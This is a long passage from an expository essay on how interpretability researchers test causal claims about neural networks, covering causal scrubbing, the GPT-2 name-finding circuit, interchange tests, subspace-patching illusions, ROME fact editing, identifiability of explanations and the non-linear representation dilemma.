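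The search adjusts the rotation until the algorithm seems to fit, so it can overfit like a curve with too many parameters. Testing on new pairs of inputs helps, but if they resemble the old ones, the variable may still exist only for that narrow kind of input. Researchers also have to limit the mappings they allow, because almost any network provably passes the test for any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrary.

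Geiger and colleagues cite encouraging evidence from a 2025 study by Huang and others, who located variables using only linear mappings. Those variables helped predict how well models would do on variations of a task. For example, a question about whether a price falls between two amounts might use Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. The currency shouldn't matter to a model that compares the numbers, so a failure would suggest that the model hadn't used the same algorithm for the new question.

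### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, approaches the problem from the other side. Researchers make only replacements that shouldn't matter if their hypothesis is right, and check that the output stays the same. In Erik's account, the method works roughly like this:

1. Write the hypothesis as a diagram of steps and match each step to a part of the network.
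2. Unfold the network into a tree, with a separate copy of a part for each route from the input to the output that passes through it.
3. Choose a base input and work out the result of each step in the hypothesis.
4. Give the routes different inputs, chosen at random from those that leave all these results the same. For parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, use activations from any input.
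5. Repeat this for many base inputs and compare the network's average output with its usual average.

In the handmade network, the second pair of (1, 1, 0, 1) doesn't match. If only that fact matters, we can give units 3 and 4 the values they have for (0, 0, 1, 0), whose second pair doesn't match either, without changing the output. Their values change from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the output stays at 0.01. Suppose somebody claims instead that units 3 and 4 only record whether the fourth input is 1. Then using their values from (0, 0, 1, 1), where the fourth input is also 1, should leave the output unchanged. The output changes to 0, so the claim is false.

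Unfolding the network makes the test stricter. Units 3 and 4 normally send the same values to every unit in the next layer, but in the tree, each of those units can receive values from a different input. Suppose the inputs can be any whole numbers from 0 to 3 and the first pair differs by 1. The network correctly says "yes" whether the second pair differs by 1 or by 3. But if the part that computes |a − b| receives a difference of 3 while the part that subtracts 0.99b receives a difference of 1, the output is 2 − 0.99 − 0.99 = 0.02, which means "no". Causal scrubbing can therefore count against a hypothesis that passes every ordinary interchange test. This reveals a real fact about the network, that it relies on both parts receiving the same difference. But they always do in a normal run, so someone who only wants to explain the network's normal behaviour may reasonably ignore it.

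Causal scrubbing is more lenient in other ways. A hypothesis that every part of the network matters and that each part stores everything it receives allows no replacements, so it always passes and explains nothing. Comparing averages can also hide errors. If the replacements raise the hotel classifier's score by 3 on one review and lower it by 3 on another, the average doesn't change. The method can require a lot of computation too, because the number of routes may grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

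Erik proposes checking each step of an explanation separately. For example, a program might simulate a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another), and an explanation might describe the same calculation with coarser rounding. Each step is almost perfect, but tiny errors grow so quickly that the final positions soon have nothing in common. Interchange tests and causal scrubbing would reject the explanation, although it describes very well how the program works. But checking steps separately can miss duplicates. If a network averages the results of two copies of a mechanism, Erik's method will often accept an explanation that mentions only one copy.

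### A circuit that finds a name

Duplicate components complicated one of the best-known studies of a circuit. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found 26 attention heads that seemed mostly responsible for this behavior. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Others use this information to turn later heads' attention away from "John", and the later heads copy the remaining name to the output.

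The researchers measured performance by subtracting the model's score for the wrong name from its score for the right one, before the model converts scores into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. To test the circuit alone, they replaced the other heads' activations with averages from similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. The averages kept information about grammar but removed information about which name was repeated.

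If F is the average score difference, M is the whole model and C is the circuit, they required three things:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit, where C∖K and M∖K are the circuit and the model with those heads knocked out.
- **Minimality:** for every head *v* in the circuit, there should be some set K of other heads for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

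Faithfulness here means only that the circuit performs about as well as the model, a narrower sense than Jacovi and Goldberg's. The gap between the two in performance was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness is necessary because a model may have redundant parts. Suppose it contains two identical circuits, each able to produce the right answer on its own. An explanation that mentions only one of them is faithful. But if we knock out that circuit in both the explanation and the model, the explanation has nothing left while the model still works, so their performance differs greatly.

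Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. When they knocked out all the heads that normally copy the name, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. After they added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, knocking out random sets of heads, or all the heads with a given job, affected the circuit and the model about equally. But when they searched one head at a time for the sets whose removal affected the two most differently, they found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole score. The circuit was therefore still incomplete. Most of the sets this search found mixed heads with different jobs and were hard to interpret.

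Every head passed the minimality test, though some only barely. For each one, the researchers found a situation in which removing it changed performance by at least 1% of the model's original score.

They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Someone who checked only faithfulness would have preferred the simpler circuit, but it did much worse when the researchers knocked out random heads or all the heads with one job.

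Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find sentences that the model completes incorrectly. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the drink, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit, but they had used the explanation to make a risky prediction about new inputs, and the prediction was correct.

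The explanation leaves out the MLP blocks, which the researchers kept running throughout. When they knocked out every MLP block after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so the 26 heads can't do it alone.

A circuit's score can also depend on the sentences researchers test it on. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of circuits found automatically in GPT-2, each limited to 5% of the model's connections. A circuit found using sentences about two people scored 0.07 for faithfulness on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three people. A claim about how the model finds "the right name" should therefore specify the kinds of sentence it covers.

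### Hypotheses from a replacement model

Attention heads are fairly coarse parts, and one head may do several jobs, so researchers now often look for circuits made of features instead. Barez and colleagues describe a method that starts by training a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates a model's MLP blocks using features, most of which are inactive on any one input. Substituting these features for the MLP blocks gives a replacement model that is easier to read.

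For a single prompt, researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes directly to later ones:

contribution of *s* to *t* = activation of *s* × change in *t*'s input per unit of *s*

If a feature has an activation of 4 and each unit of activation raises a later feature's input by 0.5, the feature contributes 2 to that input. Researchers make this calculation possible by holding the attention weights fixed at their values for the prompt. They then remove small contributions and group similar features because the full graph is usually too large to understand.

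The graph is accurate about the original model only as far as the replacement works the same way. A transcoder only approximates the MLP blocks, and it might compute the same output differently. Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graph also can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. An attribution graph is therefore better treated as a source of hypotheses, which researchers can test by changing features in the original model.

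In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They prompted it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and in the graph, features for Texas appeared to lead to the answer "Austin". When they suppressed those features in the original model and activated features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, because a general disruption would be unlikely to produce the capital of California. But the experiment tests only a small part of the graph, and only for prompts of this kind.

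### Four tests and their controls

Barez and colleagues recommend four tests of whether a set of components, S, causes a behaviour. Performance can be any measure that suits the task, such as the difference between the scores for two names.

| Test | What researchers do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablate S | 1 − (performance without S ÷ usual performance) |
| Sufficiency | Ablate everything except S | performance with only S ÷ usual performance |
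| Interchange | Move S's activations from input 2 to input 1 | (patched result − result on 1) ÷ (result on 2 − result on 1) |
| Specificity | Ablate S and measure other behaviours too | effect on the target behaviour ÷ total effect on all behaviours measured |

The 26 heads in GPT-2 small have a sufficiency score of 0.87 by these formulas. The heads that normally copy the name have a necessity score of only 0.05, because the backup heads replace them. A low necessity score may therefore mean that a component does nothing, or that another component can do its job. Barez and colleagues say that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

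Suppose that in an interchange test on names, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" is −3.5 on one sentence and +3.5 on another. If researchers patch a circuit's activations from the second sentence into the first and the difference becomes +2.1, they have recovered 5.6 of the 7 points between the sentences, or 80%. This measure becomes unreliable when the two sentences give similar results. If the differences are 1.0 on the first and 1.1 on the second, and the patched run gives 1.5, the recovery is 500%.

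Specificity depends on which other behaviours researchers measure. If ablating S has an effect of 2.0 on the target behaviour and a total effect of 1.0 on three others, its specificity is 0.67. If they add ten more behaviours, each with an effect of 0.1, the score falls to 0.5, although S hasn't changed. So researchers can fairly compare the specificity of two circuits only if they measured the same behaviours for both.

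Barez and colleagues also want researchers to run the necessity and sufficiency tests on randomly chosen sets of components of the same size. These sets serve the same purpose as the random directions in the emotion experiment. They don't ask for random sets in the interchange and specificity tests, though researchers could easily use them there too.

The benchmark *MIB* (2025) tests how well methods find circuits and locate the variables of a proposed algorithm, using interchange-intervention accuracy for the variables. Distributed alignment search did best at locating variables, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. The search had an advantage because it learns its rotation from the results of interchange interventions and is then scored on new interventions of the same kind. But this advantage doesn't explain why the autoencoder features failed to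 beat the neurons.

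## How a passed intervention test can mislead

Distributed alignment search keeps adjusting a direction in a model's activations until patching along it changes the output as an algorithm predicts. It can therefore settle on a direction the model never uses in normal operation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen with a network of three hidden units.

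### A route that opens only during the test

The network receives a number, x, and outputs the same number:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit copies the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. They call the second unit dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero.

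Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. If a researcher instead patches along the direction that weights the first two units equally, the sum of those units must rise from 1 to 5, so the patch adds 2 to each. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5, from 2 × 2 + 1. The disconnected first unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and the dormant second unit passes it to the output.

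Someone who checked only the outputs could conclude that the first two units store the input. Rejecting every patch that creates an unfamiliar state wouldn't help. The first and third units are equal on every input, so (1, 0, 5) never occurs in normal operation either.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model must track whether the repeated name came first or second. They searched for a direction that holds this information in the residual stream after one layer, and for another in the MLP block inside that layer, which earlier work had found contributes little to the task. They measured how much each patch reduced the difference between the scores of the right and wrong names, so 100% means the scores are equal on average. They then repeated each patch after removing the part of the direction that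 later steps can't read (for the MLP block) or that the three main name-copying heads can't read (for the residual stream).

| What they patched | Reduction in score difference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
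| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |

The direction in the MLP block lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole block slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They expect most MLP blocks between two communicating parts of a model to contain such a direction. Alternatively, the block might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, with the patch changing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because the same cancellation would have to happen in many blocks.

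Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the search, which several of them helped develop, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object that the check for illusions would also reject the third unit of the small network. Raising that unit by 2 while lowering the second unit by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the third unit's direction has a disconnected part too. Without this part, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

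That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. If we stretch it back to length 1, the patch gives 5 again. The suspicious direction through the first two units also gives 5 when stretched, and it gives 2.6 without stretching, which is better than the third unit. The check therefore doesn't distinguish the two in this network, with or without stretching. Makelov and colleagues say that the labels in their small example are artificial, since rotating the axes makes the suspicious direction look like the genuine one.

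The evidence from GPT-2 is therefore more important, and both groups got nearly the same numbers from it. Wu and colleagues consider a 4% success rate a failure to find anything, because they routinely get much higher rates, such as about 85% with Alpaca. They also distrust the reduction in score difference as a measure. For example, if a model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and a patch lowers this to 50.25%, the score difference falls by half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the measure in their original paper, arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to the same task, so a part that reliably halves the difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

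Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", because if patching a direction changes the output, that is a real fact about the network. The fact, though, is about what the network would do under an unusual intervention. A claim about why GPT-2 wrote "Mary" is about the routes it used in that run, and patching the whole block is good evidence that it didn't use this route.

### Locating a fact and editing it

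If researchers know where a model stores a fact, it seems natural to edit the model there. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used activation patching to locate facts such as the Eiffel Tower's being in Paris, and then changed the weights of an MLP block to replace them. Their method, ROME, adds a simple correction to the block's last set of weights, W:

new weights = W + *ab*ᵀ

Here *a* and *b* are lists of numbers. If the block's activations are *x*, the correction adds (*b* · *x*) × *a* to the block's output. The method chooses *b* so that *b* · *x* is large when the text mentions the Eiffel Tower, and *a* so that adding it makes the model output "Rome". If *b* · *x* is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and 0.01 for the Colosseum, the model's answers about the Colosseum should hardly change.

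Successfully editing a fact in a block doesn't prove that the fact was stored there. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues reported that such edits could also work in layers where the fact supposedly wasn't stored. Similarly, a company can change what an employee receives by changing the salary in its records or by adding a correction just before the bank transfer. The correction works even though salaries aren't stored at that point.

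Makelov and colleagues later suggested how this happens in a model. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they could closely imitate ROME's edits by intervening on a single direction in the MLP block. When they removed the disconnected part of this direction, the intervention barely made the false answer more likely. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant route in a block that normally has no role in recalling the fact. Such an edit still serves its purpose, which is to change the model, but its success isn't evidence of where the fact was before.

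They also searched for directions that swap one fact for another. Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to these searches. Each search used a single pair of facts for both training and testing, so the direction it found might mean only "give the other answer". The objection doesn't apply to the comparison with ROME, which used edits produced by a separate method.

Other researchers found in 2023 that editing one fact often fails to change facts that follow from it. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might still give French as the language that visitors to the tower need to speak. We'd expect this if the edit only added a new response to certain prompts, but it could also happen if the model stores the related facts separately.

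Patching an activation shows what the output would be if that activation had come from another input, while editing shows what it would be if the weights were different. There may be many places where changing the weights would have the desired effect.

### Several explanations that all pass

Even when an intervention uses only a model's normal routes, more than one explanation may predict its result. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data single out one set of values for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in the same sense. They trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

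An algorithm could compute XOR by checking whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and answering 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another could check whether the first input alone is 1 and whether the second alone is 1, and answer 1 if either check succeeds. It's possible to build a network that passes every interchange test for both algorithms:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), h₃ = x₁

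k₁ = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃ − 1), k₂ = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂ − h₃)

output = k₁ + k₂, where anything above zero counts as 1

In the first hidden layer, h₁ is above zero if at least one input is 1, and h₂ is 1 if both are. Patching h₂ from (1, 1) into (1, 0) changes the output from 1 to 0, as the first algorithm predicts. In the second hidden layer, k₁ is 1 if only the first input is 1, and k₂ is 1 if only the second is. Patching k₁ from (0, 0) into (1, 0) also changes the output to 0, as the second algorithm predicts. The other swaps also match the algorithms' predictions.

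Méloux and colleagues found this kind of ambiguity with both of the main ways to look for an explanation. When they searched a single trained network for the two candidate XOR algorithms, they found perfect implementations of both, each in several places. When they looked for circuits first, they found many that reproduced the network's outputs exactly, and each circuit had several consistent interpretations.

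A single circuit can have two interpretations, depending on what we take its activations to mean. Suppose a unit is on only when two earlier units are both on. If "on" means "true" for all three, the unit computes "and". If "on" means "false", it computes "or", because the result is false only when both earlier values are false.

Some of these explanations can be combined, even if they formally conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The two accounts of the XOR network above conflict by this definition, but we could combine them by saying that the network makes the first pair of checks in one layer and the second pair in the next. The two accounts of networks that combine shuffles of cards were partly compatible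 in a similar way. Researchers who find only one account may present it as the whole algorithm.

The networks in the experiment were also tiny. A language model has far more parts where an algorithm could be found, which should allow more competing explanations, but it also does more varied tasks, which could rule more of them out. The experiment shows that a perfect score doesn't guarantee a unique explanation, but it leaves open how many explanations to expect for a circuit in a language model.

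One response is to stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues discuss this option alongside stricter tests and combinations of several tests. Accepting multiple explanations works well if they all predict the same results for everything people want to do with the network. If they predict different results for removing a unit, researchers can remove it and check.

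### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the task. The researchers had deliberately tested many spots without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem. They replaced the weights of BERT, an early language model from Google, with random numbers, then gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main patterns in its activations correlated with whether the reviews were positive, and a probe could predict sentiment from them better than chance. As with the sparse autoencoders that Heap's group trained on random transformers,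 these findings may be accurate, but they can't be evidence of what BERT learned, because the randomized model had no training.

Intervention tests don't avoid the problem. In the experiments with tiny networks, researchers found multiple incompatible explanations even for networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues compared probes of a trained network with probes of copies with random weights, which removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. They regard this comparison as a very low bar, though. It can show that training affected the result, but a wrong explanation of the trained network could still pass.

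They therefore propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. Each candidate, *e*, then has an average error:

L(*e*) = average over questions *q* of D(network's answer to *q*, answer *e* gives to *q*)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The problem is identifiable if a single candidate has the lowest average error.

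The hotel classifier shows why the choice of questions matters. In the altered version, units 41 and 12 always have the same activation, but only unit 12 affects the score. Suppose that, according to one explanation, unit 41 contributes −3.0 to the score of each review in a certain group, and according to another, unit 12 does instead. If all the questions are about the scores of unaltered reviews in this group, both explanations have an average error of zero. Now suppose that one question in ten is about how ablating one of the two units would change the score. The explanation that cites unit 41 is wrong by 3.0 on each of these, so its average error rises to 0.3, while the other's stays at zero.

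Patching a particular part of a model on particular inputs has a definite, measurable effect. People often confuse measuring that effect with finding where the mechanism is located, which may have no unique answer because another part might be able to do the same job. If two circuits do equally well, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report that uncertainty, much as a clinical trial reports a range for a drug's effect.

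The proposal still leaves the most important choices to the researcher. Someone who considers only one kind of explanation may get a unique but wrong answer because the right one was never a candidate. A small margin of uncertainty is reassuring only if the candidates include the explanations that informed critics would suggest.

### Any network and any algorithm

Causal abstraction requires that matching interventions on an algorithm and a network have matching effects. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves, much more generally, that if researchers may use any mapping between the two, then under fairly mild assumptions every network meets this requirement for every algorithm for its task.

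Roughly, the proof needs these conditions:

- The network gives the same answers as the algorithm.
- It is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit inside it.
- Different inputs produce different activations in each layer, so no layer loses track of the input.
- Every output the algorithm might require is one that some activation in the layer would produce.

The task with two pairs of objects shows why an unrestricted mapping makes the test so easy. Each of the four objects is 0 or 1, so there are 16 possible inputs. Suppose a network has simply memorised the 16 answers, and each input produces its own activation in the hidden layer. The algorithm, by contrast, checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. We can make a table that sorts the activations by what the algorithm would have found:

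| | Second pair matches | Second pair differs |
|---|---|---|
| First pair matches | 4 activations, answer "yes" | 4 activations, answer "no" |
| First pair differs | 4 activations, answer "no" | 4 activations, answer "yes" |

We then number the activations in each cell from 1 to 4. To change the algorithm's result for the second pair, we move to the other cell in the same row and pick the activation with the same number. For example, the base input (1, 1, 0, 1) is in the top right cell. If the source's second pair matches, we replace the base's activation with one from the top left cell. That activation belongs to an input whose pairs both match, so the network and the algorithm both output "yes". All 256 combinations of base and source pass the test for either pair.

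The network never computes whether any pair matches. We did that ourselves when we made the table, and the patch only swaps in the activation from another input that has the right answer. Sutter and colleagues' theorem covers networks with continuous activations and many layers, but the problem arises for the same reason, which is that a mapping with no limits can carry out the algorithm's computation even if the network doesn't.

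The experiments suggest that this problem also arises in practice. On the task with two pairs, flexible mappings reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of more than 80% in networks with random weights. On the task with Mary and John, they reached 100% in randomly initialised language models. Flexible mappings also fitted the algorithm to the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task even after training. The theorem assumes that a network already gives the right answers, but a flexible mapping can apparently produce them by setting activations to values that lead to the right name.

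Hilary Putnam raised a version of this problem in 1988. He argued that on a simple view of computation, ordinary objects would implement almost any program. Suppose a program for a traffic light goes from red to green to yellow. A rock warming in the sun passes through three temperatures, so we could call them "red", "green" and "yellow" in that order and say that the rock is running the program.

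An obvious reply is that a real traffic light would also respond correctly if a pedestrian pressed the button, whereas the labels on the rock don't specify what would happen in that case. David Chalmers developed this reply into a stricter account, which requires a system's parts to correspond to the parts of the computation and affect each other in matching ways. According to Geiger and colleagues, the new theorem is a stronger triviality argument because it applies even to accounts that require the right causal relations and responses to interventions. Many people had assumed that such requirements would rule out the trivial cases.

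### Control without much explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. They grant that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the mapping shows in principle how to control the network as if the algorithm were running. They find it hard to see what more we could demand if we only wanted to explain a fixed list of one network's inputs and outputs. But they say that a claim about what a network implements can be true without explaining much.

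Their reason is that people almost never want to understand only the cases they've already tested. They want to know what a model will do with new inputs, how it will change after further training, and how it will handle a task that nobody has fully defined. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying she checks each pair and then compares the results. We should expect her to manage pairs of arrows too, provided she can tell up from down. If she couldn't, we would conclude she hadn't learned the general method.

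The table for the memorising network fails this test. If someone enters (2, 2, 3, 1), the table has no cell for the new activation, so we can't use it to predict what the network will do. The claim that units 3 and 4 of the handmade network hold the result for the second pair does better. When that pair is 3 and 1, the units' values are 2 and 0, so we can predict that the network will treat the two numbers as different and answer "no".

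Even the control is less useful than it sounds, because we have to work out the result we wanted to learn from the intervention before we can carry it out. To choose the right replacement from the table, we need to know which input produced the current activation and what the algorithm would answer after the change.

The study by Huang and others, which used prices in unfamiliar currencies, is better evidence that a located variable can explain something. According to Geiger and colleagues, its predictions worked on variations where other methods of prediction could fail. Unlike a table made for the old questions, a located variable can show whether a model handles a new question with an algorithm it already uses.

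### Limits on the mapping

The simplest way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to allow only linear mappings, such as the rotations in distributed alignment search. But some networks may store information in other ways, which a linear search would miss. In 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, used an activation's direction to store which symbol they had seen and its size to store the symbol's position in the sequence. Unrestricted mappings, however, can find almost any algorithm in almost any network, and there is no agreed principle for deciding how much to restrict them. Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma.

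Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needs a non-linear mapping. Allowing only linear mappings is therefore a sensible starting point for these models, though there may be no known exceptions only because researchers have mostly looked for linear mappings. Geiger and colleagues expect the right limit to differ between kinds of system and task. They also note that complicated mappings can be very hard to find in practice, and that Sutter and colleagues failed to learn some of the mappings that the theorem guarantees exist.

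Sutter and colleagues found that the mappings needed for a perfect score became simpler as the Pythia models learned. This suggests measuring accuracy at several levels of mapping complexity, rather than choosing one limit in advance, for both the trained network and random copies of it. If both score 100% with a very flexible mapping, researchers learn little about either. If the trained network scores 90% with a simple rotation and the random copies score 50%, training has probably produced something that the rotation describes.

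A simple claim is also easier to test on new inputs. The table needs 16 entries when each object is 0 or 1, and 256 when each can be any whole number from 0 to 3. The description of units 3 and 4 is the same length in both cases, so we can use it to predict the results for the extra 240 inputs before running them. A simple description can still be wrong, but then some of those predictions should fail.

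Neither precaution would necessarily have shown that the direction Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's MLP block was misleading. It was a single linear direction, and they had tested it on sentences with names, places and wording not used in the search. They found the problem by removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the block's output and by patching the whole block. These tests showed that the direction's effect depended on a route the model didn't normally use.

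## Whether interpretability claims must pass an intervention test

Makelov and colleagues exposed the misleading direction in GPT-2 by running further interventions after the first had given the expected result. So passing an intervention test isn't enough to establish a claim, but it might still be necessary. The argument for requiring one runs as follows:

1. To say that part of a model computes, mediates or controls something is to say what causes the model's behaviour.
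2. Evidence for a causal claim has to come from interventions.
3. We should therefore accept such a claim only if it has passed an intervention test.

Joshi and colleagues defend the first premise by pointing to the words researchers use. Someone who writes that an attention head mediates a behaviour, or that a feature controls a capability, is making a causal claim. Studies of probes support the second premise. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang found that probes could learn random labels. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues found that how easily a probe could extract a property didn't correlate with how much the property mattered to the model's task.

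### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi build a version of the requirement into their definition of mechanistic interpretability. They count an explanation as valid if it is:

- model-level, so that it explains the network's output probabilities and not the behaviour of a larger system with random sampling or tools;
- ontic, so that it cites things that really exist in the network instead of convenient fictions;
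- causal-mechanistic, so that it traces a continuous chain of causes from input to output without unexplained gaps;
- falsifiable, so that some possible result would show it to be wrong.

None of these conditions requires anyone to have run an experiment. The claim that unit 41 causes the hotel classifier's label could meet all four before anyone had ablated the unit. Intervention appears only in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's separate conditions for saying that activations represent a property.

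Most research cannot meet the requirement that an explanation have no gaps. Taken literally, the requirement would exclude one of the best-tested explanations of a language model, the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John, because that explanation leaves out the MLP blocks. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi are defining a field, and they say that work outside it can still be useful, so failing one of their conditions is not a reason to reject a claim altogether.

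### Refusal on three rungs

Joshi and colleagues state the requirement more flexibly. They sort questions by the rungs of Pearl's ladder (association, intervention and counterfactual) and ask that the evidence for a claim come from a rung at least as high as the claim's. Their example is models that refuse harmful requests.

To put invented numbers on their example, suppose a model receives 200 harmful requests and refuses 100 of them. A certain activation is high on 100 requests, and the model refuses 95 of those. When researchers set the activation high on all 200, the model refuses 180:

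p(refusal) = 0.5

p(refusal | high) = 0.95

p(refusal | do(high)) = 0.9

We couldn't have inferred the third figure from the second alone. If an earlier layer had caused both the high activation and the refusals, setting the activation high would have left refusals at 100.

The researchers then pick one request where a jailbreak, wording designed to get around refusals, had worked. They ask whether the model would have refused that request if the activation had been high.

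| Question | Claim the evidence supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Does the activation go with refusal? | "We can decode refusal from this layer." | "This layer computes refusal." |
| Does changing the activation change refusal? | "Changing it here changes refusal on the requests we tested." | "This is the refusal mechanism," or "This will work on new jailbreaks." |
| Would this request have met with refusal? | "With this change, the model would have refused this request." | "The same change would work on other requests." |

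### Running the same prompt again

In medicine, the question about a single case can reasonably be treated as the hardest, because no patient can both take a drug and go without it. If a drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 90%, it may have cured 40 patients in every 100 and harmed none, or cured 45 and harmed 5, and nobody can tell which. The total of 180 refusals is ambiguous in the same way, since the change may have turned 80 answers into refusals, or turned 90 answers into refusals and 10 refusals into answers. But anyone with the model can check what happened to each request.

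Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable. They base this on Pearl's three steps for answering counterfactual questions. We infer the hidden background factors in a particular case from what happened, make the change, and work out the result with those factors held fixed. They say that activation patching makes the change but lacks the causal model needed for the other two steps. For example, they consider a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have written if its fifth layer had held the activations for "The Colosseum is in".

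Researchers can find out directly what would follow from a change by making it and running the network again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a network is a deterministic function, so researchers can reproduce their experiments perfectly. The prompt and the weights determine its calculations, so there are no background factors to infer. When a chat service picks each token at random, researchers can record the random draws too.

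Suppose a model refuses whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below its probability of refusing. The probability was 0.3 and the number was 0.6, so the model complied. If a patch had raised the probability to 0.8, the same number would have produced a refusal. If nobody had recorded the number, we would know only that it was above 0.3. The chance that it was also below 0.8, so that the patched model would have refused, is 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or 71%. This is lower than the 80% chance of refusal in a new run with the patch.

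The effect of removing a component depends on what else we hold fixed. Knocking out the heads that copy the name in GPT-2 small would probably have harmed performance more if researchers had also frozen the backup heads at their usual activations. So Joshi and colleagues are right that someone who calls a component necessary should say what they are holding fixed. Anyone with the weights can then check the claim.

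Claims about concepts are much harder to check. Suppose someone says that a model complied with a harmful request because it didn't recognise the harm. To test this, researchers could copy in activations from a plainly worded version of the request, or they could increase activation along a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. If the model refuses after one change but complies after the other, we can't tell which result shows what it would have done had it recognised the harm. "Largely unverifiable" fairly describes claims like this one, but not claims about a particular change to particular activations.

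In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared researchers' wording with their evidence. Claude Opus 4.5, with some human checking, assigned rungs to 186 claims from 50 papers. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence, but that count depends on how the study classified words. Joshi and colleagues treated "encodes" as potentially counterfactual, although some researchers may use it only to mean that a probe can find the information. They treated "the circuit" the same way, although they say in an appendix that going from finding a circuit to calling it the only one isn't a problem of rungs. They attribute the result to a young field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

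### Claims that aren't about causes inside the model

The argument for an intervention test applies only to causal claims, and interpretability researchers make other kinds too. "We can decode refusal from this layer" is a claim about what information the layer contains. Researchers should test it on new requests and check that the probe does worse on random labels, but ablating the layer wouldn't show whether the claim is true. Buijsman's best cases are about mathematical limits, which require a proof.

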